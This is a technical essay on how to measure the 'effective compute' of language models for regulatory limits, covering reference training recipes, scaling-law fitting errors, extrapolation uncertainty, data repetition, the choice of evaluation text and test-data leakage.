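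Porian and colleagues found out why Kaplan's rule was off by reproducing the experiment and correcting one thing at a time. With Kaplan's settings on one of their two datasets, the best number of parameters grew as C^0.84. (Kaplan's raw exponent was 0.88, and the 0.73 already included a correction for batch size.) Counting the operations in the output layer lowered the exponent to 0.71. Kaplan had also used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was about as long as the smaller models' entire training should have been. Shortening the warmup lowered the exponent to 0.60. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that learning rate decay was the problem, but matching the decay to the length of each run only lowered the exponent to 0.57. Finally, choosing the batch size, learning rate and one of AdamW's constants separately for each model size gave 0.50, even without decay.

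Pearce and Song started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, excluded embeddings from the parameter count as Kaplan had done, and simulated models in Kaplan's range of sizes. The fitted exponent was 0.74 to 0.78, although the underlying law implies 0.46 to 0.51. They confirmed the effect on five tiny real models, which gave 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. Pearce and Song attribute more of the discrepancy to how parameters are counted than Porian and colleagues do, mainly because they set out to explain the corrected 0.73 rather than the raw 0.88.

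Kaplan's mistakes all concern items in the table of things to freeze. The warmup, batch size and counting method suited large models but were wrong for small ones, which made the results misleading.

### Old or recent, dense or sparse, shared or private

An old recipe gives a long historical record but is a poor reference for current models. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of sparse Transformers trained with ever more compute. Their multiplier grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2x when measured against a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token. The recipe also affects the measured size of an increase in effective compute. With the slopes that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, an increase that counts as 4x against their modern Transformer would count as 4.3x against their older-style Transformer and almost 7x against the LSTM.

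Old recipes are also hard to tune fairly. The LSTM settings that Gundlach and colleagues took from the literature included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On their web text, an LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it. Keeping dropout would have made every later model look better by comparison. They warn that untried settings might improve the LSTM further, since few people have studied how to scale one. A recent recipe has been studied more, and evaluators don't need to extrapolate its curve as far to reach a frontier model's loss.

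A sparse reference has the advantage of resembling the models it will measure. Microsoft AI's base model, for example, activates about 35 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters for each token. But a dense reference is easier to reproduce, because a sparse recipe must also specify details such as the number of experts and the method for spreading tokens among them. Microsoft AI found that the best method can depend on whether each expert has a limit on how many tokens it accepts. If sparsity multiplies effective compute by a constant factor, such as the 2x that Gundlach and colleagues take from the literature, that factor cancels out when a dense reference is used to measure increments between sparse models. If the factor grows with scale, a dense reference will overstate those increments.

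A public recipe lets anyone rerun the reference models. Wen and colleagues used public text collections and released their code and training records. A public recipe also protects trade secrets, because a developer measured against it has to disclose only a loss. A developer's own recipe is likely to be better tuned and to give a curve closer in slope to that of the developer's models, but outsiders cannot check the curve without seeing the recipe and the text. Microsoft AI built its corpus in-house, so nobody else could repeat its reference runs. It also adds each accepted change to the next baseline, which suits a company looking for improvements but would change a regulator's standard over time.

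If each company has its own reference curve, not even increases in effective compute can be compared between companies unless the curves are parallel. Outsiders could not check this if the recipes are secret. A rule that covers several companies therefore needs a common reference, even if it fits some of them less well than their own reference would.

For that purpose, a recent, public, dense Transformer trained with AdamW is probably the best choice. AdamW's tuning rules are the most tested, and it is less sensitive than Muon to poorly chosen settings. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, picking settings at random from a fixed pool worsened the study's validation measure by 7.5% with AdamW and 13.7% with Muon. A body without a stake in the results should tune the models and publish the losses. Companies can keep their private references for research and report increments on both. A large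 difference between the two increments would suggest that the curves have different slopes or that one of them is badly tuned.

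## Training the reference models, fitting the curve and reading off the result

Once the recipe is frozen, the evaluator can build the reference curve by training a grid of small models, fitting a curve with three constants, and testing the fit on a larger run. Suppose the evaluator uses the recipe of Hoffmann and colleagues to measure the step in effective compute between two models with held-out losses of 2.00 and 1.95. The step is 3.1x with the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published, but 6.0x with constants that other researchers later fitted to data from the same training runs.

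### From compute budgets to a curve

The evaluator first chooses a series of compute budgets, such as 3 × 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and trains models of several sizes at each. Because C = 6ND, a model's size determines how much text it is trained on at a given budget. At 10²⁰ FLOP, a model with 400 million parameters gets 42 billion tokens, and one with 1.6 billion gets 10 billion. The smallest models have too little capacity and the largest are trained on too little text, so plotting loss against size at each budget gives a U-shaped curve. The evaluator uses the lowest point of each U as a point on the reference curve.

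The sizes don't have to be close together, because the U is flat near the bottom. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, a model 1.4 times too large or too small wastes about 4% of its compute, and one off by a factor of two wastes about 14%. If neighboring sizes differ by a factor of two, one of them is always within a factor of 1.4 of the best size.

A common way to find the bottom of the U-shaped loss curve at each budget is to fit a parabola. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that this gives a slightly wrong answer even on data without noise, because the U isn't a parabola. Under the Chinchilla law, the error in the best size is about 4% when the sizes range from 1/16 to 16 times the best, and 0.3% when they range from half to double the best. The error can be larger in real experiments, especially if the best size is near the edge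 of the range. On the runs that Meta used to plan its Llama 3 model, the parabola method overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%, which would waste 6.5% of a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An error of that size matters little for a reference curve, but the evaluator should still check that the lowest loss at each budget lies well inside the range of sizes.

Each run takes its learning rate from the recipe's tuning rules. *ArchSpace* (2026) separates the effect of tuning from the effect of scale. It fits the curve to the lowest loss in each group of runs, then holds that curve fixed and fits a second formula for the loss that a poor learning rate or batch size adds. On larger runs not used in the fit, the curve alone was off by 0.33% on average. According to the second formula, imperfect settings added at most 0.0018 to the loss in those runs.

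Two runs with identical settings end at different losses because each starts from random parameters. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) put the difference at up to 4%, which is far too much error for a reference curve. The evaluator should therefore repeat some runs with different random seeds and average their losses. Picking the lowest loss from many noisy runs would make the reference recipe look better than it is.

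The evaluator now has one loss for each budget and can fit the reference curve, L = E + k · C^(−γ). For any given γ, this formula is linear in E and k, so ordinary regression gives the best values of both. The evaluator then only has to try closely spaced values of γ and keep the one that fits best. Czech and colleagues use the same method for the full law in N and D, where they only have to search over the two exponents.

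The formula has to include E. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page for exploring fits to one family of models, also offers a power law without E, but notes that it predicts too low a loss at very large compute. An evaluator who used that power law would underestimate effective compute in that range.

One could instead fit the law in N and D to every run on the grid and derive the curve from that. This uses more of the data but seems to extrapolate less well. In *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla law predicted the losses of held-out runs near the best split with an error of 3.47%, compared with 0.77% for a law with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters.

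The last step before using the curve is to test it. The evaluator writes down a predicted loss for a model trained with much more compute than any in the fit, then trains that model and compares its actual loss with the prediction. If the two are close, the evaluator can invert the curve.

### A forecast made in advance

The best public example of such a test is Delphi, a suite of models from Marin, an open language-model project. The model card for Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes a recipe with a dense Transformer, public training text, published code, and formulas for the learning rate. This recipe is close to the reference recommended above. The main difference is the optimizer, a variant of Adam that keeps the norm of each weight matrix constant and so needs no weight decay.

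Marin registered a forecast for its largest run before training it, and the final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens, which took about 10²³ FLOP. The largest run used to fit the curve took 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the forecast extrapolated to 333 times as much compute.

*Meta Models* (2026), which tests machine learning methods for predicting the results of training runs, gives a less favorable figure for Marin's forecast. The suite has 81 runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and seven larger ones, three at 10²¹, three at 10²² and one at 10²³. The forecast was off by 0.018 on average over the seven larger runs. If both figures refer to the same loss, the forecast was less accurate on the smaller of these seven runs than on the largest, and the 0.2% was partly luck. It was still much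 more accurate than a Chinchilla law in N and D fitted to the 81 runs, which was off by 0.149.

Marin's forecast for a later run was less accurate. The team had only four smaller runs to fit and assumed that E was 1.5. The later run crashed about 15% of the way through training. According to *Meta Models*, the forecast was off by 0.058 on average up to that point, even though it was made for the same stage of training. A method that also used the first 4% of the run was off by 0.022.

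Marin preregistered a loss of 2.252 for a sparse model trained with 10²³ FLOP, and the finished model's loss was lower (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). In a measurement, a loss below the forecast is as much of an error as one above it, even though a lower loss is better for people who want to use the model.

Other groups have built similar grids. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) released 255 models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP each. The research institute Ai2 compared architectures in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) by training models of seven sizes, each on five amounts of text. It averaged the loss over 11 held-out datasets and solved the fitted law for compute. An evaluator who accepts an existing recipe can measure the loss of released models like Delphi's on the chosen text and may not have to train any small models.

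### Two readings of the same two losses

Return to the models with losses of 2.00 and 1.95. With the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, the inverse of the reference curve is the formula already used to judge Kaplan's rule:

C_eff = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5

where 6.5 is 1/γ (6.51 before rounding). The older model's loss is 0.31 above E, so its effective compute is 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The newer model's loss is 0.26 above E, which gives 3.5 × 10²³. The increment is 3.1x. One can also calculate it directly:

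increment = ((L_old − E) / (L_new − E))^(1/γ)

The constant k cancels, so for two given losses the increment depends only on E and γ.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the law. They didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the more than 400 runs from a published graph, reading compute and model size from each point's position and loss from its color. Their result was

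L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With the best split between parameters and data, the inverse becomes

C_eff = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.8172)^5.61

With these constants, the older model has an effective compute of 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP and the newer one 1.5 × 10²⁴, so the increment is 6.0x. If a rule limited each step to 4x, the developer would break it under these constants but comply under the other set.

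The higher E causes the difference. It cuts the older model's distance from E from 0.31 to 0.18 and the newer one's from 0.26 to 0.13, so the same 0.05 drop in loss covers a much larger share of the remaining distance. Changing E alone would raise the increment from 3.1x to 8.0x, but the new curve is also steeper, which lowers it to 6.0x.

Besiroglu and colleagues found two reasons why the original constants fit poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded them for publication, and rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program also averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them, which made the values so small that they met the program's stopping criterion too early. Stopping early also explains their implausibly narrow confidence intervals, which would have required about 600,000 training runs.

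Rounding did more damage to the fit. Restoring the unrounded constants raises the log-likelihood, a measure of how well a formula fits the data, from 562 to 838, and refitting raises it only to 880. But refitting has the larger effect on the increment. The unrounded constants lower the older model's effective compute from 1.1 × 10²³ to 7.8 × 10²² FLOP but raise the increment only from 3.1x to 3.2x. Refitting then nearly doubles the increment, so a curve can look good on a graph of the data and still be badly wrong about increments.

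The new constants are more believable because they fit the data better and imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues used for their own large model and that their other two methods suggested. The original constants imply about 70. But the new constants are also uncertain. The standard error of E is 0.03, and with γ unchanged, lowering E by that much gives an increment of 4.5x, while raising it gives 9.2x. A proper refit would also change γ, which would offset part of this effect. The newer model's loss of 1.95 is also below 2.00, the lowest value on the graph's color scale, so the curve has no data there.

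*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the original parameter counts are ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that this hardly affects the main conclusions, which are about how to split compute between parameters and data. The best split doesn't depend on E, so a scaling study can estimate it reliably and still be a poor basis for measuring effective compute.

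### How an error in loss becomes an error in compute

Taking logarithms of the reference curve gives

ln(L − E) = ln k − γ · ln C

so a small error dL in the loss changes the result by

d ln C_eff = −dL / (γ(L − E))

With the original constants, γ is 0.154. At a loss of 1.95, an error of 0.01 changes ln C_eff by 0.01/(0.154 × 0.26), or about 0.25, so effective compute is off by roughly 25%.

The error grows as the loss approaches E because L − E is in the denominator. As the curve flattens, the same drop in loss takes more compute, so the same error in loss also corresponds to more compute. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) uses this relation to argue that AI progress will stall unless computing keeps getting more efficient. On the original curve, halving the distance to E takes 91 times the compute and doubles the effect of any measurement error.

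| Held-out loss | C_eff, original constants | C_eff, refitted constants | Change in ln C_eff per 0.01 of loss, original | Same, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2.00 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 1.95 | 3.5 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 1.90 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| 1.80 | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | none | 0.59 | none |

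The two curves give compute estimates that differ by a factor of 1.4 at a loss of 2.50 and by a factor of 15 at 1.90. A loss of 1.80 is below the refitted E, so no amount of compute would reach it on that curve. If a real model scored 1.80, the evaluator would know that the fitted E was too high for a recipe like that model's, but would have no effective compute to report.

The formula also converts the loss errors of successful forecasts into errors in effective compute. On the original curve, missing a loss of 1.95 by 0.2%, as Marin did for its largest run, would mean an error of about 10% in effective compute. The average error of *ArchSpace*, 0.33%, would mean about 16%. An absolute error of 0.018 in loss, Marin's average over seven runs, would put effective compute off by a factor of 1.6.

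Increments are less sensitive to errors that both models share. If all the reference losses are 0.01 too high, for example, effective compute at a loss of 1.95 is off by 25%, but the increment from 2.00 to 1.95 is off by only 4%. Independent errors don't cancel like this. If each model's loss has its own random error of 0.01, the logarithm of the increment has an error of about 0.33, and the 3.1x step could easily be anything from 2.3x to 4.4x. It therefore helps to measure both models on exactly the same text with the same software.

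### Beyond the largest reference run

To measure a frontier model, the evaluator usually has to extend the curve past the data. An error in the exponent γ has a limited effect on measured increments in effective compute. If γ is 5% too low, a true 4x step comes out as about 4.3x, however far the curve extends. The error in effective compute itself is larger because it accumulates at about 12% for every factor of ten in compute beyond the last reference run. An error in E is worse for increments, since its effect grows as the loss falls.

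E is hard to pin down from small runs. At small budgets the loss is far above E, and a curve with a higher E and a steeper slope looks almost the same as one with a lower E and a gentler slope. To measure this ambiguity, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, used the standard method to fit the law in N and D to four published sets of runs, including Delphi, the Llama 3 runs and the reconstructed Chinchilla data. They then searched for other constants that fit the data at least as well. When they extended these fits to 300 times the largest training compute, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

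Some of this disagreement comes from the standard fitting method, which starts from a grid of guesses and improves each one step by step. It left a fitting error 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But a better search doesn't solve the problem. In an artificial example with a simple three-constant curve, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits with errors within 1% of the best whose predictions differed by a factor of 75 at 300 times the range of the data.

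They solve this by reporting the whole range of good fits. They divide the possible values of the constants into boxes. After a change of variables, raising any constant raises the predicted loss, so the predictions at two opposite corners of a box bound all the predictions inside it. They discard each box in which even the most favorable predictions within these bounds fit too poorly, split the others, and repeat. For a three-constant curve, this took under a minute for each end of the range. For the five-constant law in N and D, it required too much computation at the precision they needed.

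Marin's forecast was much more accurate than such ranges would suggest, even though it extrapolated 333 times beyond its data. This shows that a careful team can choose a good curve, but the small runs alone could not have proved it was the right one. An accurate forecast at 10²³ FLOP also doesn't guarantee an accurate one at 10²⁵ FLOP.

An evaluator can gauge the risk of extrapolating by removing the largest budgets from the fit one at a time and checking how well the curve predicts them. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) did this with Delphi, using the loss on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The predictions became inaccurate once enough of the larger models were left out of the fit. The same suite that gave an excellent forecast on general text can therefore give a poor one on narrower text.

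The evaluator should then calculate the increment separately under every acceptable fit. In the worked example, the two curves give estimates of the newer model's effective compute that differ by a factor of 4.3, but their estimates of the increment differ by a factor of only 1.9. If a rule limits the increment to 4x and the estimates range from 3x to 6x, the evaluator can't determine from the measurement whether the developer complied.

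More reference runs would narrow the range but cost more. Czech and colleagues assume that an Nvidia H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 50% of its peak speed. By their figures, 10²³ FLOP would cost about $57,000, but this assumes a peak speed that the chip reaches only in 8-bit arithmetic. Delphi used 16-bit arithmetic, which costs about twice as much. The table applies this higher price to single runs with 25 tokens per parameter, the ratio in Delphi's largest model.

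| Reference run (FLOP) | Approximate cost | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | $110,000 | 0.65 trillion |
| 10²⁴ | $1.1 million | 2 trillion |
| 10²⁵ | $11 million | 6.5 trillion |
| 10²⁶ | $110 million | 20 trillion |
| 10²⁷ | $1.1 billion | 65 trillion |

The small runs are cheap by comparison. Delphi's 81 smaller runs would have cost less than $30,000 in total even if each had used the largest budget among them. At the largest budgets, one run at the predicted best size is enough because the U is so flat.

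Suppose a developer trains a model with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as Meta's Llama 3 405B, using a recipe ten times as efficient as the reference. Matching its loss with the reference recipe would take 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $400 million, about ten times as much as the developer's run. A reference run at 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about a quarter as much as the developer's run and require extrapolating the curve by a factor of 38 in compute. If the reference runs stopped at 10²³ FLOP, the factor would be 3,800, far more than Marin tested. For a rule that could block a model, the 10²⁵ run seems worth the money, particularly since every company under the rule could use the same curve.

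### When unique text runs short

Text may run out before money does. The Chinchilla law assumes that every training token is new, but a recipe with a fixed corpus has to repeat text once the budget is large enough. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a law that counts the unique tokens D separately from the total number of tokens seen, T:

L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c · N^p/D^q

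L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The three terms of h stand for too little capacity, too little training, and overfitting, which happens when a model memorizes its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text.

If the amount of unique text D is fixed, longer training can remove only the middle term. A larger model reduces the capacity term but overfits more, so at some size the two effects balance and the loss can't fall any further. The reference curve therefore levels off above E. At that best size, the remaining h shrinks as D^(−αq/(α+p)), so only more unique text can lower the loss at which the curve levels off.

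Bryant and Liu tested several scaling laws on nine sets of runs, holding back either the runs with the most compute or those with the most unique data. Their own law had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 tests. When they held back the runs with the most compute, the Chinchilla law's typical error was 2.3% on the original Chinchilla data but 9.3% on a set of language models trained on repeated text. Better regularization helps, but loss still has a floor. When Kim and colleagues used much stronger weight decay, loss fell as a power law in model size, and they estimated the best achievable loss from the level at which that law flattens out.

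Repeating training data can ruin a measurement of effective compute because it raises the floor of the reference curve above E. Near this higher floor, small errors in loss turn into enormous errors in compute, just as they do near E. A frontier developer with more or better text may well train a model whose loss is below the floor, and then no amount of compute on the curve matches that loss.

The definition therefore has to specify what happens when the corpus runs out. One option is to end the curve there, so that a real training run can always check it. At 25 tokens per parameter, a corpus of 10 trillion unique tokens would be enough for runs up to about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The other option is to assume an unlimited supply of fresh text of the same kind and extend the curve fitted to runs without repetition. A rule about frontier models will probably need this second option, because only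 it can give a figure for models far beyond the corpus. Effective compute beyond the point where the corpus runs out is then the compute needed for a training run that nobody could carry out, so the definition should mark that point to show users which figures a real run could confirm.

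## Choosing the text on which loss is measured

A reference curve holds for only one held-out text, and two models can swap ranks when the evaluator switches to another. This is easiest to see in models that differ only in their training data. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) trained 417-million-parameter models with the same architecture, each on about 8 billion tokens from one of three collections. FineWeb-Edu contains web pages filtered for educational value, and C4 contains general web pages. The Pile, used without its copyrighted parts, also includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code.

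| Training text | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on the Pile | Loss on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.89 | 3.74 |
| The Pile | 3.32 | 2.75 | 3.77 |
| C4 | 3.29 | 4.05 | 3.82 |

Each model took about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The original curve of Hoffmann and colleagues can be used to convert the gaps in loss into rough ratios of effective compute, though they fitted it to other text. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu has about 7 times the effective compute of the one trained on the Pile when loss is measured on FineWeb-Edu, but less than a hundredth when it is measured on the Pile. On RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages that neither trained on, their effective compute is within about 10%. Each model has learned the topics, vocabulary and formatting of its own collection, which helps it predict similar text, so the ratios of 7 and 100 don't measure how much better either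 model is in general.

A developer can seek this advantage deliberately without training on any test questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports on more than 500 models, some trained on web pages chosen for their similarity to practice questions from ten benchmarks. On average, matching the performance of these models with unfiltered pages would take 4.7 times the compute, but the multiplier was 10.4 on easy science questions and only 1.8 on a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to. On a separate set of 39 benchmarks, models trained on the matched pages came third, behind models trained on pages selected by a general-purpose quality filter.

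### When the choice matters

Losses on different texts are closely related, and the relation shows when an evaluator has to worry about the choice. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six collections, 88 models on each. They found that a model's loss L₀ on text like its training text predicts its loss L₁ on some other text:

L₁ = K · (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

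E₀ and E₁ are the lowest losses that models trained on that collection can reach on the two texts, and K and κ are fitted constants. A similar formula relates the losses of two equally large models trained on equal amounts of different text. Its κ was between 0.88 and 1.13, so loss fell at similar but not identical rates on all six collections. The losses of six models trained with about 20 times the compute of the largest runs used for fitting were also close to the predictions.

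If the reference models and the measured model all follow this formula with the same constants, the reference model that matches the measured model's loss on one text also matches its loss on the other. Both texts then give the same effective compute. The choice of text matters only if the measured model's losses on the two texts are related differently.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are saved states of models during or after training, and found that the relation between losses on different texts depends mostly on the training text. Changing the tokenizer had a slight effect, and replacing the Transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, had almost none. Model size, context length and the optimizer settings they tried made no visible difference. Most of these models were small, but the pattern was consistent. A better architecture or optimizer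 should therefore multiply effective compute by about the same factor whether loss is measured on prose or code, whereas the factor for better training text can differ greatly between the two.

There may be exceptions while a model is still training. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) tested stronger weight decay during the first tenth of training, using separate models for each kind of text. At the end of that phase, it had lowered loss most on multilingual text, by 0.061, compared with 0.039 on web text. By the end of training, multilingual text had the smaller gain, 0.008 compared with 0.011 on web text. An evaluator who compares domains should therefore use finished models.

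The share of each kind of text in a training corpus matters, as well as the sources. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) fitted a coefficient for how much each kind of text speeds up progress on a task. For a programming test, the coefficient was +0.47 for code and −0.45 for web text. For a test of following instructions, code also had the largest coefficient, +0.88. Because the shares add up to one, the negative coefficient for web text may partly reflect that more web text leaves less room for code and mathematics.

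If a reference corpus lacks a domain, it can be impossible to measure effective compute in that domain. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that when models had trained on web text with little or no code, their code loss improved less and less as their web loss fell. The lowest code loss predicted for these models was also well above that predicted for models trained on code. If the reference recipe used such a corpus, a new model trained on plenty of code could reach a loss below that minimum, and its effective compute on code would be undefined. The reference corpus therefore needs a good share of text from every domain in the test.

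### How much progress comes from better text

The experiment on recipes and text described in the first section suggests that the choice of test text matters a lot. It would hardly matter if developers improved only their recipes. The two researchers combined each of seven yearly recipes, from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from Ai2, with each of seven text collections. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, comes from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a classifier trained to pick pages that improve models.

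They trained models at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, all with GPT-2's tokenizer and a context length of 2,048 tokens. For each combination of recipe and collection, they varied the model size and used held-out loss on that collection to find the best size. Loss is a fair measure for this comparison because every model in it trained on the same text. To compare collections, they used benchmark scores instead, mostly from multiple-choice questions in English. They ran at least three random seeds for each point on their scaling curves. To calculate a multiplier, they found the least compute the newer recipe or collection needed to match the older one's score.

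The multipliers at 10¹⁹ FLOP are 12.0 for text and 3.7 for recipes, equivalent to 1.51x and 1.24x a year. At 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the researchers trained each of the 49 combinations of recipe and text collection once. An additive fit with one fixed effect for each recipe and one for each collection explained 88% of the variation in scores, so they concluded that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the joint gain of about 15x, which is barely larger than the gain from text alone. Gains that add up on a benchmark do not necessarily multiply when converted into compute.

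Two of their results show how much the choice of measure matters. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the recipe of GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, scored worse on the benchmarks than GPT-2's, though it had scored better at smaller budgets. Yet its held-out loss on FineWeb-Edu was lower than that of GPT-2's recipe. The researchers suspect noise in the benchmarks, and loss is probably the better guide when only the recipe differs. Models trained on the Pile also scored much worse than those trained on OpenWebText, although the Pile is newer and larger. Its patents, legal opinions and GitHub code do little to help a model answer English quiz questions, but they might well have given it the higher score on a test of code or scientific text. Using benchmarks instead of loss avoided favoring one collection's held-out text, but the result still depended on the domain tested.

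The researchers list several reasons for caution. Their models were tiny, and large models may depend less on careful filtering because they have spare capacity. They tuned mainly the learning rate, so the true uncertainty about the recipes is larger than their error bars. They extrapolated to get the multipliers for GPT-NeoX and the Pile. They did not test newly collected or AI-generated text, better tokenizers, or improvements that only help at large scale or with long contexts. A different choice of recipes, collections or benchmarks would also have changed the numbers.

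Other evidence also suggests that the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 may not hold for frontier models. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, keeping only the best 3% of the text worked best at 10²⁰ FLOP, but keeping 30% was better at 10²³ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues note that in an earlier comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of each other in compute efficiency, though the creators of one newer collection claimed a 10x gain. Still, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. If so, most of a frontier model's multiplier depends on the test text.

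### One broad corpus, a weighted mix or private text

The simplest choice is one broad corpus, such as a held-out part of the reference recipe's own training text. It is easy to describe and covers many subjects, but most of it may have little to do with the abilities that a rule is meant to limit. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) tests this choice by ranking models by their loss on several texts and comparing each ranking with the one by average benchmark score. Agreement was 42% for held-out training documents, 87% for selected web pages, 93% for text from benchmarks and 94% for selected code. The high figures are partly a result of selection, because Yandex chose the code for its agreement with programming benchmarks. The selected texts also led to different predictions about the best training settings, so Yandex averaged several of them.

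Loss on broad text tracks task performance better in other work. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), a single curve related validation loss to task performance for all the models, which differed in size and in the method used to stretch a limited supply of training text. Models that differ greatly in quality are easier to rank than close competitors, which may explain part of the contrast with Yandex.

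A second option is a weighted mix of domains that matter for the risks in question, as Anthropic planned with coding and science. *SuperValid* (2026) gives some support for measuring domains separately. It divides text from outside the usual training distribution into six domains. Loss on each domain predicted the benchmark scores of open models from different families with a mean squared error of around 0.001, or typically about three percentage points.

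Each domain needs a precise description. "Code" is too vague, for example, because programming languages differ in how predictable they are. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted a separate curve to each language and found that they were clearly ranked, with C# the most predictable and Python the least. The description should state how much of each language the test set contains.

The evaluator also has to decide how to combine the domains. Suppose a test consists of prose and code, and the reference recipe has these invented curves:

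L_prose(C) = 1.8 + (C/10²²)^(−0.15)

L_code(C) = 0.6 + 0.5 · (C/10²²)^(−0.15)

The older model was trained with the reference recipe and 10²³ FLOP, so its losses are 2.508 on prose and 0.954 on code. The newer model was trained on much more code and has losses of 2.438 and 0.859. Its effective compute is 2 × 10²³ FLOP on prose and 8 × 10²³ FLOP on code, or 2x and 8x that of the older model.

The evaluator can combine these into one increment in at least three ways. The first is to average the losses and invert the averaged reference curve. With equal weights, the newer model's average loss is 1.649 and the averaged curve is 1.2 + 0.75 · (C/10²²)^(−0.15), which gives an increment of 3.1x. Averaging the logarithms of effective compute gives 4.0x, and averaging effective compute itself gives 5.0x.

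| Weight on code | Average the losses, then invert | Average the logarithms of effective compute | Average the effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.4x | 2.8x | 3.5x |
| 50% | 3.1x | 4.0x | 5.0x |
| 75% | 4.4x | 5.7x | 6.5x |

The weights can decide whether a step stays within a 4x limit, such as the one in Anthropic's trigger, but even with the weight fixed at 50%, the method of averaging could decide it. Averaging the losses gives prose more influence than its stated weight, because the reference loss on prose is twice as far above its floor as the loss on code is above its own. Using one broad corpus has the same problem, though it is harder to see, because the corpus's loss is already an average weighted by each domain's share of the text.

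Averaging effective compute gives too much influence to the domain where a model is already strongest. Suppose the next model quadrupled its effective compute on prose, from 2 × 10²³ to 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and stayed at 8 × 10²³ on code. With equal weights, the average would rise from 5 × 10²³ to 8 × 10²³, a step of 1.6x. Averaging the logarithms gives a step of 2x and counts a doubling equally in every domain, so it is probably the best default for a rule about steps.

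Even so, an average can hide a large step in a dangerous domain if the steps in other domains are small. A rule could instead limit the largest step in any domain, which is 8x in the example. But the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so this rule would need more test text for each domain or a higher limit. With either rule, the evaluator should publish the step for every domain.

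The third option is private text, such as unpublished manuscripts that a regulator buys or a company's internal code. Developers can't easily have trained on it unless it is their own. But outsiders can't judge whether the text is representative, so the evaluator should at least publish the text's sources and their proportions. Private texts can also be combined using weights.

The text is easier to change than the training recipe. If the evaluator has kept the reference models and their training corpus covers the new text's domains, the evaluator can run them on the new text and fit a new curve without retraining them.

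### Leaked text

A small leak of test text into the training data can greatly inflate a model's measured effective compute. Suppose a model has a true loss of 1.95, but 1% of the test text leaked and the model has memorized those passages perfectly. Its measured loss falls by 1%, to about 1.93, which raises its effective compute by about two thirds on the original curve of Hoffmann and colleagues. If 2.6% of the text had leaked, effective compute would quadruple. The same change in loss has a smaller effect on the steeper curve that *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) fits to small models, where a loss 2–4% too high is equivalent to wasting 19–33% of the compute.

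Public test material often leaks into training data. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) found 14.1% of MMLU and 32.0% of Math-500, a set of mathematics problems, in widely used open training datasets.

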